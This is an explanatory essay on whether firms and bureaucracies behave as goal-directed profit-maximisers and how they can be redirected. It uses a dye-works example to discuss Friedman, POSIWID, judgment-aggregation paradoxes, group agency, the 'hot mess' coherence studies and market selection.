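# Do firms and bureaucracies act as goal-directed optimisers, and how can people redirect them?

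## What it means to call an organisation a goal-directed optimiser

An optimiser is a system that compares its options and picks the one that scores highest on some objective, as a chess program does. Economists commonly model companies as optimisers whose objective is profit, and people speak in a similar way when they say that a company wants market share or a ministry wants a bigger budget. How literally to take these descriptions matters to anyone who wants to change how a company or agency behaves, because the methods that will work depend on what the organisation responds to.

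A firm is an organisation that sells goods or services and has to cover its costs from the proceeds. A bureaucracy is a body of salaried officials who work under written rules and a chain of command. Large firms contain bureaucracies. A tax office is almost entirely a bureaucracy, and its funding comes from a budget that politicians approve.

An objective is something the decision-maker wants as much of as possible. A constraint is a condition that a decision has to meet, and exceeding it has no added value. The same quantity can be either. In an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), the former banking regulator Dan Davies recalled that Herbert Simon, an economist who studied administration, used to treat profit as one of the constraints on a company, which owes its investors a reasonable return while it does its work. If investors need 5% and the firm makes 12%,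 a firm of Simon's kind can spend the extra on its main purpose, while the textbook firm, whose objective is profit, tries to make 13%. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they want, as when a school counts exam passes because nobody can count learning.

### Three claims in one phrase

"This firm maximises profit" can mean three things. The weakest claim, as-if maximisation, is that a model of a profit-maximiser predicts the firm's behaviour well, whatever goes on inside the firm. A stronger claim is that the firm is goal-directed, meaning that it has a goal and adjusts its means to reach it. The strongest is that the firm is an optimiser, meaning that it finds the best option available.

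The example of a small dye works on a river shows how these differ. Dyeing a bolt of cloth costs the works £4. At a price of *p* pounds, customers bring 120 − 10*p* bolts a day, so daily profit is (*p* − 4)(120 − 10*p*). Profit is highest at a price of £8, when the works dyes 40 bolts and makes £160 a day.

Suppose that the founder, long dead, left a rule to charge double the cost. The clerks follow it, and nobody tries to maximise profit or even looks at it, yet the price is £8, exactly as the maximising model predicts. The prediction holds only until conditions change. If more expensive dye raises the cost of a bolt to £5, the best price becomes £8.50 but the rule gives £10, and the works makes a profit of £100 a day when it could have made £122.50.

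Suppose instead that the works has an owner who does care about profit. She reads the accounts every week, tries £6, then £7, and drops a supplier who has become expensive. At £7 she clears £150, decides that this is a good living and stops looking, which economists call satisficing. Her works is goal-directed by any ordinary standard, but it never finds the best price. It would be an optimiser only if she went on to compare every price open to her. She would then post the same £8 as the clerks, and an outsider who saw only the price list could not tell the two apart.

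### Friedman's case for "as if"

Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that economists need not distinguish firms that try to maximise profit from firms that only behave as if they do. The essay's central thesis is that a hypothesis should be judged by its predictions, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later volume of studies on the essay, calls it the most cited and most controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics.

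Friedman argued that, under a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they knew their cost and demand curves and expanded each activity until one more unit would cost as much as it brought in. He thought asking businessmen how they set prices was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they had lived so long. He compared his claim to the formula *s* = ½*gt*², which gives the distance *s* that a body falls in time *t* in a vacuum, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula also works for a compact ball dropped from a roof, and nobody rejects it because there is air around the roof, but it fails badly for a feather. He also compared firms to leaves, which grow on a tree as if each had sought the most sunlight, and to an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he had solved the equations.

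Friedman had two reasons for confidence in the hypothesis. The first was market selection, since firms that strayed far from the hypothesis would lose resources. The second was that economists had applied it to countless problems without seeing it contradicted. He thought this record was the more important evidence, but conceded that it was extremely hard to document.

Friedman's argument is sound as a rule of method for the purpose he gave it. A forecast of the price can be correct despite the clerks' ignorance. But he added that success at one purpose does not guarantee success at another. His example was basing-point pricing, a system in which sellers calculate delivery charges from agreed locations and so end up quoting the same prices. The hypothesis that firms seek returns by any means, including monopoly, may predict well where this practice appears. It won't necessarily show a prosecutor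 whether the firms conspired, and a court would want letters and memoranda as evidence of that. Someone trying to change a firm is closer to the prosecutor than to the forecaster. A new tax or a new owner puts the firm in circumstances where nobody has yet checked the model, just as the £5 cost did to the dye works.

### Four tests

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines an agent as any entity that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals, whether a person, an organisation or an AI system. On this definition, very little has to be going on inside an organisation for it to have a goal. When a driver sees someone walk straight up to a crossing, for example, it is quicker to infer that the person means to cross than to work out where the leg movements lead. Korinek and Balwit accept that the boundary is fluid, so a robot may be an agent at work and a piece of metal at the scrapyard.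 The clerks with their rule meet this definition as long as costs don't change. Four other tests are stricter.

The most familiar test is consistency of choice. If the dye works prefers new vats to a delivery cart, and a cart to a second clerk, it should prefer the vats to the clerk. Economists call this transitivity, and they usually add completeness, the ability to rank any pair of options. If its choices are circular while prices and circumstances stay the same, that is evidence against the works maximising any single objective, but much weaker evidence against its having goals. Korinek and Balwit note that people weigh several values against each other, with tensions that shift over time, and may behave in ways that fit no utility function (a function that gives every outcome a score). Yet we still regard people as having goals. Passing the test proves little either, because following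 a fixed rule also produces consistent choices.

Blocking one of an organisation's means is a more revealing test. Suppose the only merchant who sells indigo closes. A dye works with a goal will find another merchant, use another blue dye or switch to red. If it keeps posting orders to the closed shop, it was following a routine. But Friedman's tree passes a crude version of this test, since its leaves stop crowding on the south side when that side is shaded. The test is therefore good evidence of a goal only when the organisation turns to means that it has not used before and that no rule prescribed.

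Another sign of an organisation's goal is whether it takes more care when more is at stake. At £7 the owner makes £10 a day less than she would at the best price, and a survey of her customers might well cost more than it brought in. If the trade were a thousand times larger, the same mistake would cost £10,000 a day, and a works that pursued profit would pay for the survey. Guessing the price just as casually at both scales would be evidence against profit as the goal, and so would staff taking more trouble over the stationery than over the price list. If clerks check every figure in the report to the owner and none in the price list, their goal is probably the owner's good opinion.

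The last test, replacing the staff, separates the organisation's goals from those of the people in it. If the owner sells, the clerks retire, and the works under a new manager turns to rare colours and exhibition prizes, then profit was the old owner's goal rather than the organisation's. If the works still pursues profit, something other than any one person sustains that goal, perhaps the accounts or the terms of its loans. The founder's rule would also outlast the staff, so persistence is evidence of a goal only if the new staff also find new ways to pursue it.

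### Why results do not reveal a goal

All of this takes time and often requires a deliberate disturbance. A quicker, popular method is to look at what an organisation produces and call that its purpose. It comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and information, to companies. In a 1979 book he wrote that the purpose of a system is what it does, a maxim now often shortened to POSIWID. *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID* (Harish, 2022) quotes the reasoning behind it, which is that a good observer attributes a purpose to a system based on its actions and the state they lead to, and that there is no point in claiming a system's purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do.

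In one of Beer's own examples of the slogan, a car maker moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car broke down in new ways while it waited. He supposed that for the company this was a system for keeping little capital in stock, while for him it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He granted that such examples might be absurd, but concluded from them that the observer imputes the purpose. Even in Beer's account, then, the same results could support two purposes. Stronger versions of the slogan leave out this qualification. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, for example, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's outputs are "precisely what it was designed to do".

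Davies uses the maxim more carefully. His subject is the accountability sink, an arrangement that produces decisions with no identifiable human owner. Asking what somebody intended does not help there, because a corporation or government department can take decisions quite distinct from the intentions of everyone in it (Davies, *The Unaccountability Machine*, 2024). According to a review, *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies* (2024), he uses the maxim to turn attention from intention to impact and to begin any reform from what the system now does. New Books Network's *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"* quotes him as saying that the system is not conscious and has no incentives, but does have "consistent patterns of response to stimuli". An observer who blocks a means is looking for such a pattern rather than for a particular result.

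In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does", arguing that it mistakes failures and side effects for aims. A cancer hospital cures about two-thirds of its patients because cancer is hard to cure, not because it aims to cure only two-thirds. New York's buses emit about four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to carry people.

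His follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, has a better argument than either example. Iran's intelligence service regularly fails to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. Someone who assumes it is trying to keep them out will still predict its behaviour far better than someone who does not. They will expect it to question security staff and try to intercept Israeli messages. An organisation can therefore have a real goal that it never reaches, and knowing that goal can still be useful. Alexander also complained that users of the slogan are vague about which system they mean. For example, a housing office may make homes slightly cheaper than they would be without it, while many other forces drive prices up.

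Some of Alexander's commenters defended the maxim fairly well. Aashish Reddy, who later replied at length in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, would apply it only to bureaucracies whose bad outcomes come from their incentives rather than from the difficulty of their task. On this view, rapid change is not the purpose of a civil service that rewards caution, whatever its leaders believe. Alexander answered that ordinary language already covers this case, since we can say that the goal is change and perverse incentives prevent it. Another commenter recalled that Beer spent his career among clients who defended failing arrangements by restating their intended purpose, and argued that people who keep such an arrangement once they know the outcome are accepting that outcome. That seems right, but accepting an outcome is weaker than aiming at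 it. When a failure is known, lasting and easy to fix, and nobody fixes it, it is fair to infer that the people in charge care more about something else.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. One commenter cited the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who advised deducing a system's purpose by watching how it behaves for a while, and added that some systems adapt when people push against them and carry on towards the same end. Alexander's prediction about Iranian intelligence is also about behaviour, and neither approach relies on a single look at the outcome. For instance, the dye works turns the river blue, but if someone fitted a free filter to its drain, it would surely not find another way to colour the water, so the blue is a side effect. If it lost its best customer, though, the owner would quickly look for another, which suggests that having customers is one of its goals.

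### Three ways to redirect a factory

Redirecting an organisation means changing what it does by changing its goal, its payoffs or the people who decide. Suppose the dye works could filter its waste for £30 a day but dumps it instead, which costs fishermen downstream £80 a day in lost catch. Korinek and Balwit coined two terms for AI systems that also fit this case. Direct alignment means that a system matches the goals of whoever operates it, which the works does. Social alignment covers everyone the system affects, and the works lacks it because people outside the business bear part of the cost of dyeing.

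The town might change the payoffs by charging £50 a day for dumping. An owner who reads her accounts will install the filter, since its £30 cost is less than the charge. The clerks who follow their rule will pay the £50 and go on dumping, because it is nobody's job to compare the two costs. A charge works only on an organisation that notices payoffs and adjusts to them. An optimiser adjusts most thoroughly, but perhaps not as the town hoped. If the inspector judges the river by its colour at noon, as a proxy for clean water, the cheapest option may be to store the waste and release it at night.

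Changing the goal means making clean water part of the works' purpose. It can be a constraint (no untreated waste, whatever the cost) or a second objective beside profit, in which case somebody has to decide how much profit to give up for a cleaner river. Economists have mostly not tried to change goals. They study how a principal, who delegates a task, can use rewards and penalties to influence an agent, who carries it out but has interests of his own. Korinek and Balwit think the two approaches differ less than they appear to. In their account, principals use incentives because they have little power to change an agent's drives, and managers or officers who inspire their people do change those drives to some extent.

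Another option is to change who makes the decisions. The fishermen might buy the works, or win a say alongside the owner in what to do with the waste. How much this achieves depends on whether the works would keep pursuing the same goal if its staff were replaced. If the goal was the old owner's own, putting a fisherman in charge changes the goal. But if the pressure to make a profit remains whoever is in charge, because the bank must be paid its interest and the manager's pay depends on the accounts, the fisherman may also be dumping dye within a year.

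## How many people's judgements become one organisation's decision

Suppose the fishermen buy a stake in the dye works, and three directors, Ada, Ben and Cass, now run it. The works still owes the bank interest, but the directors also have to turn their separate opinions into one policy. They have agreed to install a filter if, and only if, the dye is harming the fishery and the works can afford the filter.

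| | Is the dye harming the fishery? | Can the works afford a filter? | Install the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cass | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director applies the agreed rule correctly. Yet majorities hold that the dye does harm, that the works can afford a filter, and that it should not install one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already described it in courts, where a panel of three judges may find by majority that a contract was valid and that the defendant's conduct breached it, yet also find by majority that he is not liable.

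*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that a group's majority votes can contradict one another in many settings. In one example, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They would do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so each point passes by two votes to one, but all three workers vote against the guard. The votes can also take place months apart. A political party may promise in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, with both promises on record, it has to decide whether to cut other spending.

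### Three budgets and no winner

The directors' next task is a budget, and they have money for one purchase: new vats, a delivery cart or a second clerk.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | vats | cart | clerk |
| Ben | cart | clerk | vats |
| Cass | clerk | vats | cart |

On the three-member board, Ada and Cass prefer the vats to the cart, Ada and Ben prefer the cart to the clerk, and Ben and Cass prefer the clerk to the vats. Whichever option the board chooses, two of the three directors would prefer the same alternative. The board's majority preferences are therefore inconsistent, even though each director's own preferences are consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied it.

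Majority voting can produce a cycle when there are three budgets, but not when there are only two. In a companion paper, also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit cite a 1952 theorem that majority voting is the only way to choose between two options that meets a few modest conditions, such as giving every vote equal weight. In the filter vote, the contradiction came from the logical connection between the directors' questions, and the directors never had to rank rival options.

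### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit's 2002 theorem shows that replacing majority voting with a cleverer formula doesn't solve the problem. The members, numbered 1 to *n*, with *n* at least 2, judge a set *X* of propositions. *X* includes *P* (the dye does harm), *Q* (the works can afford a filter), *P* ∧ *Q* (both are true) and ¬(*P* ∧ *Q*) (they are not both true). Φᵢ is the set of propositions in *X* that member *i* accepts. An aggregation function *F* takes every member's set and returns one set for the group, Φ = *F*(Φ₁, …, Φₙ).

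The group's set should be complete, so that for every proposition it contains either that proposition or its negation. It should be consistent, which means that it never contains both. And it should be deductively closed: if the accepted propositions imply another one in *X*, the group accepts that too. List and Pettit assume that every member already meets these standards, and then place three conditions on *F*:

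- Universal domain: *F* gives an answer for every possible combination of such individual sets.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which opinions, so *F*(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) stays the same if the members swap their sets.
- Systematicity: the group treats all propositions alike. There is a single function *f* such that the group accepts a proposition φ exactly when *f*(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1, where δᵢ(φ) is 1 if member *i* accepts φ and 0 if she does not.

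Under the theorem, no *F* that meets all three conditions always returns a complete, consistent and deductively closed set. This applies to two-thirds and unanimity rules as well as simple majorities.

The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the board must treat equally popular propositions the same way. Among the three directors, *P* has two supporters, *Q* has two, and so does ¬(*P* ∧ *Q*), which Ben and Cass accept, so the board must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because *P* and *Q* imply *P* ∧ *Q*. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept *P* ∧ *Q*, which implies the *P* it has just rejected. The same argument works for larger odd numbers, because adding pairs of members, one who accepts both *P* and *Q* and one who rejects both, keeps the three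 totals equal. With an even number, a tie between *P* ∧ *Q* and its negation is enough, because the board would have to accept both or reject both.

List and Pettit concede that systematicity is a demanding condition. Under it, a board can't treat a finding of fact differently from a decision about policy, which boards routinely do. Groups can often be consistent despite the theorem, but a group that wants to guarantee consistency has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions.

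### What each way out gives up

Under premise-based voting, the directors vote on harm and cost, then apply the agreed rule to decide on the filter. They install it, although two of the three oppose it. This gives up systematicity, because votes on the filter itself no longer count. It also requires the directors to agree on which questions to treat as premises, and they may not. A director who is surer that the filter is a bad idea than of any figure in the accounts will reason backwards and conclude that the works can't afford it or that the fish are unharmed.

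A straw vote leaves the order open. The directors vote provisionally on every question, notice the contradiction and decide which result to revise. They might accept the filter after all, or keep their refusal and withdraw the finding that they can afford one. A majority is still overruled on some question, and no rule determines which, so the choice depends a good deal on what the board has already announced and who is most stubborn. If the discussion really changes someone's mind, no majority has to be overruled. But the board is then relying on its members to converge and has no way to decide when they don't, which amounts to giving up universal domain.

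List identified one kind of convergence that is sufficient when the number of members is odd. If the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other, majority voting produces the opinions of the person in the middle. Ada, Ben and Cass cannot form such a line. Ada would have to stand in the middle to separate the yes and no votes on harm and on cost, but on the filter she would then be a yes between two noes.

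The simplest remedy is to let one person decide. If Ada's opinions count as the board's, the board is as consistent as Ada, but it gives up anonymity. A milder version gives her the final word only when the votes conflict and allows the others to appeal. List and Pettit think many companies work roughly like this, since directors have implicit authority to keep the company's positions consistent and shareholders can revolt if the directors do it badly.

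A board can also give up completeness and endorse only what a very large majority supports. With *k* questions, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* rules out contradictions, because fewer than one member in *k* then dissents from each result, so at least one member must agree with all of them. For the three questions about the filter, the threshold is more than two-thirds of the board, which means all three directors. They don't all agree on any of the questions, so the board takes no position and the works continues to dump dye.

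### Whether the group is an agent

A group that revises its judgements to remove contradictions will sometimes hold a position that most of its members reject. Some philosophers conclude that such a group can be a group agent, an organisation whose decision procedure gives it fairly consistent judgements and goals of its own. Peter French defended a related view in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), arguing that a company's organisation chart and its rules for what counts as a company decision form an internal decision structure that turns what individuals do into acts done for corporate reasons. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) used the theory of voting to argue that group agents exist.

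According to *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), an agent needs beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the capacity to act on its beliefs in pursuit of its goals. The dye works might well qualify under premise-based voting, since its minutes record that the dye does harm, its policy is to prevent harm when it can afford to, and it buys a filter.

Individualists object that this is only a way of speaking. When people say that Microsoft intends to increase its profits, they may just mean that its managers, board members or shareholders intend it. List replies that social scientists cannot do without such descriptions. Economists apply rational-actor models to firms, and international relations scholars apply them to states. If we cannot explain what something does without ascribing goals to it, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe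 that it has them, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity. He does not extend this argument to pedestrians who happen to share a street, or even to workers on strike, because we can explain what happens in those cases in terms of the individuals.

Economics is a weaker example than List needs, because a model can predict well without being indispensable. For example, the profit-maximising model predicted the clerks' behaviour well, but it wasn't indispensable because their behaviour could also be predicted from the rule they followed.

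Other critics reject the inference from voting theory to group agents. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, argues that this inference depends on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that the theory's conditions do not describe how groups make judgements and are not norms that groups must follow.

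The most damaging criticism comes from strategic voting.

 

Moen (2023), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, points out that members vote to control the group. Ben opposes the filter. Under premise-based voting, he can stop it by voting that the dye does no harm, although he believes it does. The board then finds by two to one that the fishery is safe, and no filter goes in. Ben's wish to save money caused this outcome, so it is a mistake to explain it by the board's belief about fish. Moen's *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) treats group agency as a fiction.

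List holds that a group can still be an agent when its members disagree and struggle for power, as long as we still need the group's goals to explain what it does overall. This handles disagreement better than it handles Ben's tactics, where one member's motives explain the outcome and the group's supposed belief does not. But the explanation may change with time. Suppose Ben retires, and the works keeps citing the finding that the fishery is safe, refuses compensation because of it and plans a second vat house on the same basis. By then Ben's motive explains very little, and the finding has become the works' own belief. Group agency also matters in practice. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that holding organisations responsible as agents can fill some of the gaps where no individual bears enough of the blame, which are the gaps that Davies's accountability sinks create.

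### Changing the goal without changing a mind

Whether or not the board is an agent, its decisions depend on its procedure as well as its members' opinions, so whoever chooses the procedure has power over the result. The works keeps dumping dye if the chair calls a vote on the filter, but stops if she calls votes on harm and cost and applies the rule. If the same three people with the same opinions ran two works, and each works used a different one of these procedures for years, an outsider would see that only one protected the river whenever it could afford to, and would credit them with different goals.

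The budget gives the chair even more room to steer the result. She can pit two purchases against each other and then put the winner against the third. Since the vats beat the cart, the cart beats the clerk and the clerk beats the vats, whichever purchase she holds back for the last round wins. If the vats meet the cart first, for example, the vats win and then lose to the clerk. The order of questions can matter over months as well. If the party in List and Pettit's example had first voted against cutting other spending, it could not later have promised both lower taxes and more defence spending without borrowing.

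This power depends on a conflict among the majorities. If all three directors wanted the filter, any of these procedures would install it. Members who see what the chair is doing can also vote tactically, as Ben did, or demand a different agenda. Inside a firm, they may bargain in coalitions before the meeting. Still, someone who wants to redirect an organisation will often find it easier to change which questions the board votes on than to persuade or replace its members.

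### The coherence survey

If groups have to work to stay consistent, large and capable organisations may be less consistent than simple ones. A small survey suggests that they are. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran it in 2023 for his essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, which questions the assumption that a very intelligent AI would pursue one goal single-mindedly.

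Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had or were working towards doctorates and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, one of whom had also drawn up a list, then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed objective could explain an entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis, shuffled the lists and had nobody rank both qualities.

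Among living creatures, AI models and organisations, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group, though the pattern looked weaker for organisations. The error bars were smaller than the effect. However, the raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the results suggestive rather than definitive. He also suggested that clever entities may only look incoherent because people find their aims harder to follow, as a crow's are harder to follow than a sea anemone's.

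Comparisons across the categories are even less reliable. At least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual, because organisations consist of people. Sohl-Dickstein still wondered whether companies might really be more coherent than individuals of similar intelligence, because their internal rules direct many people towards one aim. Premise-based voting is one such rule, but the survey cannot show how well these rules work.

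An organisation can rank low for coherence and still be powerful. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique of later work on the same theme, agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but said it is also far more capable. Sohl-Dickstein had already allowed for this by suggesting that the capability an entity brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that formula, a firm of nine people who put 90% of their effort into one aim has about eight people's work behind it, while a muddled company of 10,000 that manages only 20% has 2,000 people's work. We therefore can't infer that an organisation is harmless because it is muddled. However, the formula overstates the large company's effective capability because it treats the other 80% of its effort as idle.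 If the sales staff are promising colours that the buyers have stopped ordering, some of that effort cancels out useful work.

### Bias and variance

A ranking by acquaintances is a poor substitute for measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper on which Sohl-Dickstein also worked, proposed a measure for AI models that separates consistent mistakes from erratic ones:

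error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their average. Suppose the right price for a bolt is £8. A factory that always charges £10 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias, and scores 0 for incoherence. A factory that charges £6 half the time and £10 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its average price is right, so all of its error is variance and it scores 1.

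Hägele and colleagues estimated these quantities by putting each question to the same model at least 30 times. They tested models current in the summer of 2025 on multiple-choice tests, programming tasks and questions about safety. Variance accounted for a larger share of a model's errors when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Within one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged.

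The main objection in the critique of the paper is to the word "incoherence". A model that is almost always right can have an incoherence score close to 1 if its rare mistakes vary, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0. In the comments, one of the researchers accepted that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term.

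The measure could work for an organisation that decides many similar cases. An inspector might send the same benefit claim, legally worth £100, to 30 offices. If the offices pay £90 on average with a standard deviation of £10, bias² and variance are both 100, and the agency scores 0.5. The inspector would learn whether to look for a common cause, such as a badly worded instruction, or for differences between offices. Panels of officials who judge independently would reduce the variance, but they would not correct an instruction that misleads them all.

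The measure is of little use for a merger or a new factory, because nobody can rerun such a decision 30 times under the same conditions. It also needs a known right answer, such as the £100 that the law gives the inspector. Even then, a score of 0 doesn't distinguish a goal from a routine. An agency that underpays everyone by £10 to protect its budget would score 0, and so would one whose clerks were copying an outdated table. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to block the agency's usual means and see what it did next. A high score can also mislead, because an organisation may be inconsistent on purpose, as when a tax office picks returns to audit at random.

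Sohl-Dickstein had suggested another measure for organisations, the share of money, staff or time spent on activities not directly linked to the mission. This measure doesn't require observing repeated decisions, but somebody has to say what counts as the mission. He gave time spent on fundraising as an unclear case. At the dye works, Ada would count the hours spent on the filter as part of the mission, and Ben would count them as waste.

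## Whether competition makes firms maximise profit

Ada and Ben may never agree on the mission of the dye works, but if it has rivals, their disagreement may hardly matter. A works that loses money year after year closes, whatever its directors believe, while one that makes money can build more vats. This process, in which profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones shrink or close, is called market selection. It was the first of Friedman's two reasons for modelling firms as profit-maximisers. If selection is strong enough, an industry will end up full of firms that behave as if they maximised profit, even if nobody in them ever tried to.

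### Survival without intention

Three years before Friedman's essay, the economist Armen Alchian published a more cautious version of the argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He began by arguing that a firm cannot simply maximise profit when the future is uncertain, because each plan open to it has a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap. If one plan has a higher average profit but could lose heavily, and another is safer but has a lower average, neither is "the maximum". Which one an owner prefers depends on her taste for risk.

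Alchian proposed looking at results instead of motives. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, although no traveller chose it for the petrol. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will be there instead, even if no driver changes course.

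His example about wages is closer to a real firm. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour and more machinery now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the industry's average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. The industry has responded to the wage as if its managers had calculated how to adjust. The same process could help a town that charges for dumping dye. Even if the clerks just pay the charge, their works will lose business to any rival that already has a filter.

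Alchian claimed less for this process than Friedman later did. To survive, a firm needs to make a profit and do better than its actual competitors, who may all be bad at business. Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing. An old family firm may also have lasted through luck, and nobody can rule this out without knowing how many firms started.

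Alchian thought that people in business imitate and experiment rather than act at random. They copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which is how he explained conventional mark-ups such as the founder's rule of doubling the cost. Their experiments lead to the best option only if the firm can tell whether a trial succeeded, which is hard if demand changed in the meantime, and if every step towards the best option is an improvement. Alchian compared the firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to come down before it can reach the top of the heap.

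According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists regard Alchian's article as a founding work of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the maximising firm. The article fits the evolutionary economists' reading better, because Alchian warned against assuming that surviving firms end up doing what they would have chosen with perfect foresight.

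### How slowly market shares move

Biologists describe the spread of a trait with the replicator equation, which works equally well for market shares. Let *s*ᵢ be firm *i*'s share of an industry and *g*ᵢ its growth rate over a year. The industry's growth rate, *ḡ*, is the average of the firms' growth rates weighted by their shares. The change in firm *i*'s share over the year is then:

Δ*s*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*) / (1 + *ḡ*)

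Suppose two dye works each have half of the trade and put their profits into new vats. The better one grows by 10% a year and the other by 6%, so *ḡ* is 8% in the first year. That year the better works gains 0.5 × 0.02 / 1.08 of the market, or just under one percentage point. After *t* years the ratio of their sizes is (1.10 / 1.06)ᵗ, which reaches two to one only after about 19 years. By then the worse works is three times as large as when it started, and its owner may well think she is doing a fine job. The better works needs about 59 years to reach 90% of the trade.

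A good method takes even longer to spread if it starts in one small firm. If that firm begins with 1% of the market and everyone else grows at 6% a year, it will need about 124 years to reach half the market.

Small mistakes barely affect how fast a firm grows relative to its rivals. The owner who settled for £150 a day could have made £160. If a profit of £160 pays for growth of 10% a year, £150 pays for about 9.4%, and a rival of the same size who charges the best price would need about 122 years to become twice her size. Long before then, the price of dye and the fashion in cloth will have changed, and the business will have a new owner.

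These calculations describe firms that all make money. Selection works much faster when the worse firm makes a loss, the case the economist Stephen Enke had in mind in 1951. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his argument that where firms compete actively, only those that come close to their best position can earn enough to survive in the long run. If new dye works keep opening until the best of them only just covers its costs, a shortfall of £10 a day becomes a loss of £10 a day, and the owner can stay open only until her savings run out and the bank stops lending to her.

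It is doubtful that real industries get that far. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), an overview of research on how firms evolve, describes models by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison, who took their parameter values from many studies of competing organisations. The simulated industries took a very long time to stabilise, and in many runs firms with the weaker strategy were never displaced if they had established themselves early.

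### What has to stay the same

Selection can favour a way of doing business only if firms keep doing it. Suppose a factory sets its price each January by rolling dice. One year it rolls £8, makes a good profit and expands. The next year it rolls £11. The factory is now bigger but no better at pricing, so its growth has not spread good pricing.

The economist Sidney Winter made persistence central to his critique of Friedman in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), Winter recalled that he built simple models of an evolving industry to see whether competition would produce maximisers, and found that the answer depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Winter's project as an attempt to identify the circumstances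 in which competition could select maximisers.

Winter argues that what persists in a real firm is mostly routine. He drew on research from the 1950s and 1960s by Herbert Simon and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who observed how large companies made decisions. Managers set prices, output and purchases by standard procedures and settled exceptions by local negotiation, rather than comparing the alternatives each time. Winter thinks the desire for profit is probably strongest among top managers, who are far from these everyday choices. He grants that leaving daily work to routine can be sensible, because it gives top managers time for other things. With Richard Nelson, he turned the idea into a general theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which firms follow decision rules and search for better ones, and more profitable firms tend to drive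 out less profitable ones.

Competition can reward the founder's rule as long as the cost of dyeing stays the same. When that cost rises, the clerks will overcharge, while better-run rivals adjust. An industry of such firms has adapted to past conditions, and how well it copes with new ones depends on whether some firms already happened to be doing something different.

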